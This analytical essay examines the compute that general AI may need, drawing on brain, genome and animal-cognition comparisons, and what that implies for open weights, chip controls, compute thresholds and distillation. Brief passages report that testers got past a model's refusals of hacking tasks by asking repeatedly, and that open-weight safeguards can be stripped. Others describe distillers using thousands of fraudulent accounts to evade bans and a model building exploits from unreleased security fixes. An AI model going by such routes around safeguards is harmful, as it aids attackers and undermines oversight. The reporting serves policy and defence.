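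The same critic thought memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, was the tighter limit. An RTX 4090 fetches about 10¹² bytes a second. A network as large as the brain would need to fetch about one byte for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take about 100 cards.

Byrnes replied that nobody needs to copy the brain's circuits. If a person's knowledge fits into 10 GB, the card can read all of it 100 times a second, and people don't seem to use everything they know for every thought. Most memories apparently stay inactive until something prompts them. For example, someone may notice nothing about a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing from school, and then see the resemblance at once.

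The critic answered that making a model more compact makes it slower to run, because a compressed model has to use nearly all its parameters for every calculation, while a large, sparse one can use only a few. Byrnes doubted that the brain gains much this way, because he estimated that GPT-3 accomplished about ten times as much per operation as the brain's language areas. The critic estimated that the two were roughly equal.

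Byrnes later accepted that a learner needs spare capacity to keep track of unlikely ideas, but he guesses that fewer than 1% of the brain's spikes are involved in this, so a running system could mostly work from a smaller store. His correction to 100 GB seems a bigger problem for the single card than he allows, because that much knowledge wouldn't fit in the 16 GB of memory he assumed. The system would have to keep most of it elsewhere and fetch it when needed.

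The objections make a good case that a faithful copy of the brain's circuits would need hundreds of cards or more, but they don't rule out a different program that does the same job on one. The more that program differs from the brain, the less we can infer from the brain about the hardware the program needs. Byrnes's estimate then depends mainly on his confidence that somebody will find such a program.

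### What fits in the genome

A much firmer limit applies to the instructions for building a brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 MB

This covers the whole body, so the part that concerns the brain must be smaller. The parameters of Llama 3 8B take up about 20 times as much space. (The genome works only inside a cell that can read it, much as a program needs a computer.)

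The human genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where each of 10¹⁴ synapses leads would take about 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. A worm's genome could hold such a list, since its 7,000 connections would take about 63,000 bits and the genome holds about 200 million.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome is too small to hold a wiring diagram, so it has to hold rules for wiring, and Zador thinks this favours simple rules that work in many situations. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use artificial networks to study how so few instructions can produce trillions of connections that already work at birth.

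Byrnes describes a simple core of intelligence in *Foom & Doom 1*. The genome's small size gives this idea some support, but it limits only the instructions for growing a brain, not the brain itself.

### Whether evolution counts as training

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from evolution rather than learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. If evolution also accounts for most of what children can do, comparing a child's learning with a model's training leaves out the much longer process that shaped the child's brain.

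Byrnes compares training an AI model with a person's learning over a lifetime. At his figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain has done about 6 × 10²² operations by the age of 20, a fifth of what it took to train GPT-3. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵, the total is about twice GPT-3's. Both totals are well below the amount of computation AI companies already use.

The genome calculation implies that evolution could pass on at most 775 MB of information, none of it about calculus or how to use a computer. Inheritance therefore can't be the equivalent of pretraining on a library, but it could include a very good method of learning and a readiness to notice faces, voices and places. Zador's examples fit this division. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability is innate, but they have to learn what goes on the map.

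Evolution clearly counts toward the scale needed to discover human intelligence, but not toward the scale needed to run it or the resources needed to train one more person. Researchers who want to train a system with as few resources as a child needs to learn would first have to find what evolution produced.

### A child's hundred million words

Children need far less language than models do. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child is exposed to fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Children therefore disprove the claim that general intelligence requires trillions of words whatever the method. Their example doesn't settle whether networks that learn by predicting text need that many.

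Byrnes's critic thinks the brain has so many synapses to make up for how little training data a lifetime supplies. Larger networks do learn more from each example. If the critic is right, a small general system would need much more data than a child gets.

But if today's networks are any guide, size can't be the whole explanation. A hundred million words is about 133 million tokens. For a network with unlimited parameters and one pass over that much text, the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 3.87, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. Even if four passes counted as entirely fresh text, the predicted loss would fall only to about 3.2. This is a long extrapolation, since the formula comes from runs with at least 5 billion tokens, but the gap is very wide.

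Children also see, touch and act, and people answer them. Sight can't be essential, because children born blind learn to talk. The rest of the difference probably comes from a mixture of innate preparation, interaction and a better learning method, but nobody knows the proportions.

### How much fits in a small brain

A honeybee has about a million neurons. *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (Chittka and Niven, 2009) reviewed experiments in which bees counted up to about four objects, sorted pictures into categories, and learned to choose whichever of two patterns matched one they had just seen. Bees transferred the matching rule from colours to patterns, and even from smells to colours, so they had learned something more abstract than a particular picture. Simulations suggested that such abilities need very few neurons. Chittka and Niven argued that large brains mostly contain more copies of the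 same circuits, which give sharper senses and more storage without necessarily producing new kinds of thought.

More recent work has made insects look even cleverer. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with a reward only after the second. No bee worked out how to open it alone, even with many days to try. The researchers taught a few bees by temporarily adding a reward for the first step, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them.

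Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2018 that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible. A network modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero can play at that level with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

The comparison works for parameters but less well for computation. A network like AlphaZero's applies the same parameters at every square of the board, so one with 50 million parameters can take about 6 billion operations to evaluate a single position, and the chess program evaluates many positions before each move. A bee's brain does at most about a billion operations a second, if its neurons fire as rarely as Carlsmith assumes human neurons do.

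Christiano's broader point was that people are bad at judging which tasks need a large brain. Chess, for example, had seemed to draw on all of a player's intelligence. He thought science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, though it isn't clear how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no more capable than a crow's, but designed for science, would beat people at it. Chess is weak evidence for this because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, while much of science is deciding what to investigate. Bees, similarly, are impressively skilled at particular tasks without having anything like a person's breadth.

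### What more neurons seem to buy

Crows and parrots look like better examples of general ability in a small brain, but their brains contain many neurons for their size. Ravens solve many problems about as well as apes do, with a brain that weighs around 15 grams. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports cell counts from the brains of 28 bird species and finds that parrots and songbirds have extremely densely packed neurons. A macaw has more neurons in its pallium, the bird's counterpart to the cortex, than a macaque has in its much larger cortex.

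Brain weight is a misleading guide to neuron count among mammals too. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size. Primates fit many more neurons into a given weight than rodents do, and a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The table uses counts and estimates from these two groups, and a whale count from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen and colleagues, 2014).

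| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | none |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee (estimated) | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | not counted | 37 billion |

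Except for the whale, the right-hand column matches most people's ranking of these animals' intelligence fairly well. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps coordinate movement. Sol and colleagues (2022), in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size in birds*, found a similar pattern across 111 bird species, in which those with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to invent new ways of getting food.

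There is decent evidence that more neurons bring broader ability, at least among animals with similar brains. Zador adds that biologists have found no fundamentally new principle in the human brain that a mouse's lacks. Humans also evolved quickly, which suggests that the change from ape to human mostly involved size and development. On this reading, human generality came from scaling up an existing design, much as supporters of the scaling hypothesis would expect.

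Pilot whales have 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as people, but they have not developed anything like human technology. Although they have no hands and little to build with, and may have abilities that nobody has managed to test, a large number of neurons is evidently not sufficient by itself.

It is also unclear whether people need all of their neurons. Carlsmith cites a finding that brain size varies as much as twofold among normal people. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann et al., 2019) describes six adults who had lost half the brain to epilepsy surgery as children. They had kept their language skills and could hold a normal conversation, though these were unusually successful cases. Half a human cortex has about 8 billion neurons, not many more than a chimpanzee's whole cortex. If these adults count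 as generally intelligent, then the number of neurons explains only part of the difference between people and apes.

Much of the rest may come from learning from other people. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from a demonstration and understanding what someone else meant. These skills let a child learn what millions of earlier people worked out. No one person invented farming or mathematics from nothing, so the resources behind an educated adult's abilities include many other people's brains.

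## What each view implies for the spread of powerful AI

Who can hold a powerful AI system depends on the resources needed to discover its abilities and the resources needed to use them. If both are enormous, a few companies and governments could keep the system to themselves. If only the discovery takes enormous resources, their control lasts until a copy leaks. If neither does, many people could build such a system from scratch.

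The table shows what different measures could achieve in each case. An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download.

| Measure | Large to find, large to run | Large to find, small to run | Small for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Limit both training and use | Slow the discovery but not later use | Little effect |
| Training-compute thresholds | Cover every developer | Cover the discoverer but can miss those who copy | Miss almost everyone |
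| Security of weights | Useful, though a thief also needs a data centre | Essential | Protects one copy but not the method |
| Limits on distillation | Slow down rivals | Slow down copying | No effect, since nobody needs a teacher |
| Rules for open weights | Affect organisations with servers | Affect everyone, but can't undo a release | Little effect once the method is public |
| Defences against misuse | Useful | Needed before the capability spreads | The main measure left |

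### When a capability needs a data centre

If general intelligence always needs a data centre, most people will use it only as customers of whoever owns one. The owner can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. Rivals with similar hardware might catch up within months, but everyone else would have to wait for computing to get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. At that rate, a system that needs 1,000 cards today would need about 20 years to fit on one card of the same price, unless better algorithms shortened the wait.

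The largest open-weight models are easier to run than their size suggests. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 594 GB when compressed to 4 bits each. That would fill the memory of 19 RTX 5090 gaming cards, before allowing for working memory. At under $2,500 each, the cards would cost less than $47,500, which is too much for most individuals but not for a small company or a criminal gang.

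Renting is cheaper still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt, using 100 million tokens, at about $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running costs would restrict a capability to a few actors only if it needed far more hardware than today's open models do. Chip controls would still limit how many copies someone could run at once.

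### From the frontier to a gaming card

The evidence so far looks more like the case in which a capability takes large scale to discover but can then run at small scale. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best open models that fit on one high-end gaming graphics card (up to 28 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 or 40 billion on an RTX 5090). The smaller models trailed by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, by a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer.

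The real delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. In its size limits, Epoch AI also assumes that a model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and the working data for that many tokens would leave enough memory for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090.

More recent figures suggest the delay is still at least six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an Artificial Analysis index that Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368 points. Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card when compressed, scored 303 on what appears to be the same index. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 points 177 days earlier.

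Open-weight models are closer to the frontier when models of any size are counted. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up when it is not significantly worse than the closed one. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the delay to six months.

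The measured delay also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure is probably the better guide to general ability. Neither figure includes the time companies spend with a model before releasing it, so the delay since a capability first existed is longer.

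For hacking, AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed closed models by about four months on short tasks and seven on simulated networks. Most open models in 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap had widened.

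AISI treats this delay as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. For a capability that can soon run on a gaming graphics card, defenders would have a few months to a year.

### Wider access and a lasting lead

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper training often doesn't let small developers catch up with large ones. In their model, the amount of compute a developer can buy with a given budget depends on hardware, and the performance it gets from that compute depends on algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). By the time a small developer can afford last year's best model, the largest developers have built a better one.

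Two years after GPT-3 appeared, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling that fast, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million after four years and $10,000 after ten. But by then, $1 billion would buy the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training as it does now.

Those delays are much longer than the months that Epoch AI and others have measured. Individuals get capable models so soon because wealthy companies train them and release the weights, which saves everyone else the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues discuss such releases as an exception to their basic model, and warn that a release cannot be undone.

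The lead can also disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no advantage at that task. But Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to reach most dangerous capabilities first. Those developers could then warn governments and build defences, for instance by using their better models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

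In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues against relying on this lead. An AI that can help someone start a pandemic can still do so when a large company has a more capable one. The company's AI protects people only if somebody uses it for that purpose and the defence works. Byrnes doubts that this will happen reliably, because powerful institutions may not try or may fail to coordinate, and defence may be inherently harder than attack. As an example, he points out that governments have not managed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, despite all the intelligence and power available to them.

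Pilz and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, and they want governments to act early on capabilities that favour attackers. The remaining disagreement is about how many harms are like this and whether the leaders would use their advantage well.

A software patch works against strong and weak attackers alike, but only after users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A more capable model on the defenders' side would have prevented this only if it also got the fixes to users sooner. Byrnes seems right that a lead is no protection in itself, though it gives defenders time to prepare.

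### What a training-compute threshold misses

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models have extra duties. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for five models and their scores on Epoch's general index of ability. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

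| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148 |

The threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. For comparison, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. Better training methods probably explain much of the 22-point gap, and they would cause the threshold to miss some models more capable than those it covers even if every capable model needed a data centre to run.

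Almost no model with 3 billion parameters will ever reach the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, however capable it becomes. VibeThinker-3B's base model took about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a twenty-fourth of the threshold. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP at that size, a developer would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens, roughly 31 times the whole Qwen2.5 dataset. The threshold also excludes inference compute, so it doesn't account for the gain when a user has a small model write 32 solutions and choose among them.

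A regulator could also count the compute that went into a model's teachers, but it would first have to find out which teachers the developer used. Testing what models can do is more direct, but someone has to identify the models worth testing. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, but this helps only if it learns about the model in time.

A compute threshold is still useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. If Pilz and colleagues are right that large developers usually discover dangerous capabilities first, the threshold identifies which companies to watch for those discoveries. It is much less useful for tracking how the capabilities spread afterwards.

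### Distillation and chips in 2026

If copying a capability is far easier than discovering it, the discoverer has a strong reason to prevent copying. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

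Chinese officials reject this account. When American officials made similar accusations earlier in the year, the Chinese embassy in Washington denied them and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously, as TechRadar reports. In July, China's commerce ministry said it understood that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Both accusations could be true, since distillation is a standard technique, but neither establishes how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

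Distillation is hard to limit because it needs little data. Just Security reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of about 670 per account. At that rate, about 1,200 accounts could collect the 800,000 samples from which DeepSeek distilled its small reasoning models in 2025. A company that bans heavy users would not catch a copier who spreads requests across many accounts.

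Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as arguing that distilled models' abilities may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation. Better detection could prevent further distillation, but models already trained this way would keep the abilities they have.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been able to use chips abroad that they could not import. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that distillation could undercut such curbs because it lets developers draw on American models' capabilities.

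Distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it. Kimi K2.5 took about 18 times as much training compute as GPT-3, whether or not its developers also distilled from another model. The Business Times reported in November that its maker, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Chip controls can therefore slow companies near the frontier, but they do almost nothing to limit the spread of a finished 27-billion-parameter model, because anyone with a gaming card can run it.

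### The benefits of spread and the rules for open weights

Developers can no longer control a model once they release its weights. AISI points out that anyone can then remove the model's safeguards, copy it and run it without monitoring. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking a few more times.

Policy in the United States has concentrated on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk, which reportedly leaves out open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington considered banning open weights but decided against it. Reviewing only closed models makes sense for early warning, since they usually acquire new abilities first, but it leaves out open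 models, whose developers, unlike those of closed models, can't correct a mistake after release.

There are good reasons not to ban open weights. Someone who runs a model at home or in a hospital doesn't have to send private data to its developer, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the model. Researchers can study its parameters directly. Open models are also cheaper to run. The simulated attack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, although Claude got further in the attack.

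Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that works on a phone without a signal. Wide access also limits concentrated power. If only a few companies or governments could run the strongest AI, they would decide who else could use it and for what, and everyone else could do little to resist them.

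Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Most of these benefits come from ordinary abilities, while the worst risks come from a few dangerous ones. That is a reason to delay the release of particular capabilities until defenders have had time to prepare, rather than restrict models simply for being small or open. Delaying a capability would be easier in biology than in hacking. A developer might leave detailed knowledge of viruses out of a model that diagnoses cassava disease, but a model that can find and repair flaws in software can probably also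 exploit them.

### If small is enough for both

Byrnes expects a new method that would need little compute for training as well. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that once researchers have found and developed this method, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a five-hundredth of the EU threshold. He thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the giant data centres were and what they were running.

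It would also be too late to restrict the hardware. Byrnes mentions that 130,000 RTX 4090 cards had reportedly been sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals. If one card is enough to run AGI, he expects AGI to be "abundant and ungovernable" without something as extreme as totalitarian surveillance. He also responds to the argument that people should develop AGI soon, before the world accumulates more chips to run it on, by saying that the world already has plenty.

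Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate the discovery itself that the option isn't worth discussing, because the work consists largely of researchers testing toy models and publishing the results. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers trying to replace them, who can present their own work as the safer alternative. He supports public education about the risks, and he wants researchers to work out how to make such a system safe well before anyone can build it.

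Those who expect compute needs to persist can reasonably answer that if early versions of a new method need huge clusters, as Byrnes's critic expects, governments could oversee the few organisations able to run them. More efficient versions would arrive later, when people had capable AI to help with defence. Byrnes replies that far more experimentation happens on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or university group might find the method and improve it with whatever hardware it had. He also thinks that only 0 to 30 person-years of work might separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, which would leave very little time to pass a law.

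The evidence so far favours the first view. Large developers have usually reached new general capabilities first, and the most capable small models owe much of their ability to larger ones. But this evidence comes from the methods that Byrnes expects to be replaced, so we can infer less from it about a new method. Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

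Governments can act before they know how much compute AGI needs. Even Byrnes thinks oversight of data centres would help slightly, and it could help a great deal if he is wrong. Relying on it alone would be a mistake, because it would fail in the situation he describes. Faster software updates and better detection of new diseases would be useful in either case. If Byrnes is right, these measures would have to be in place before the discovery, because it might spread almost immediately.
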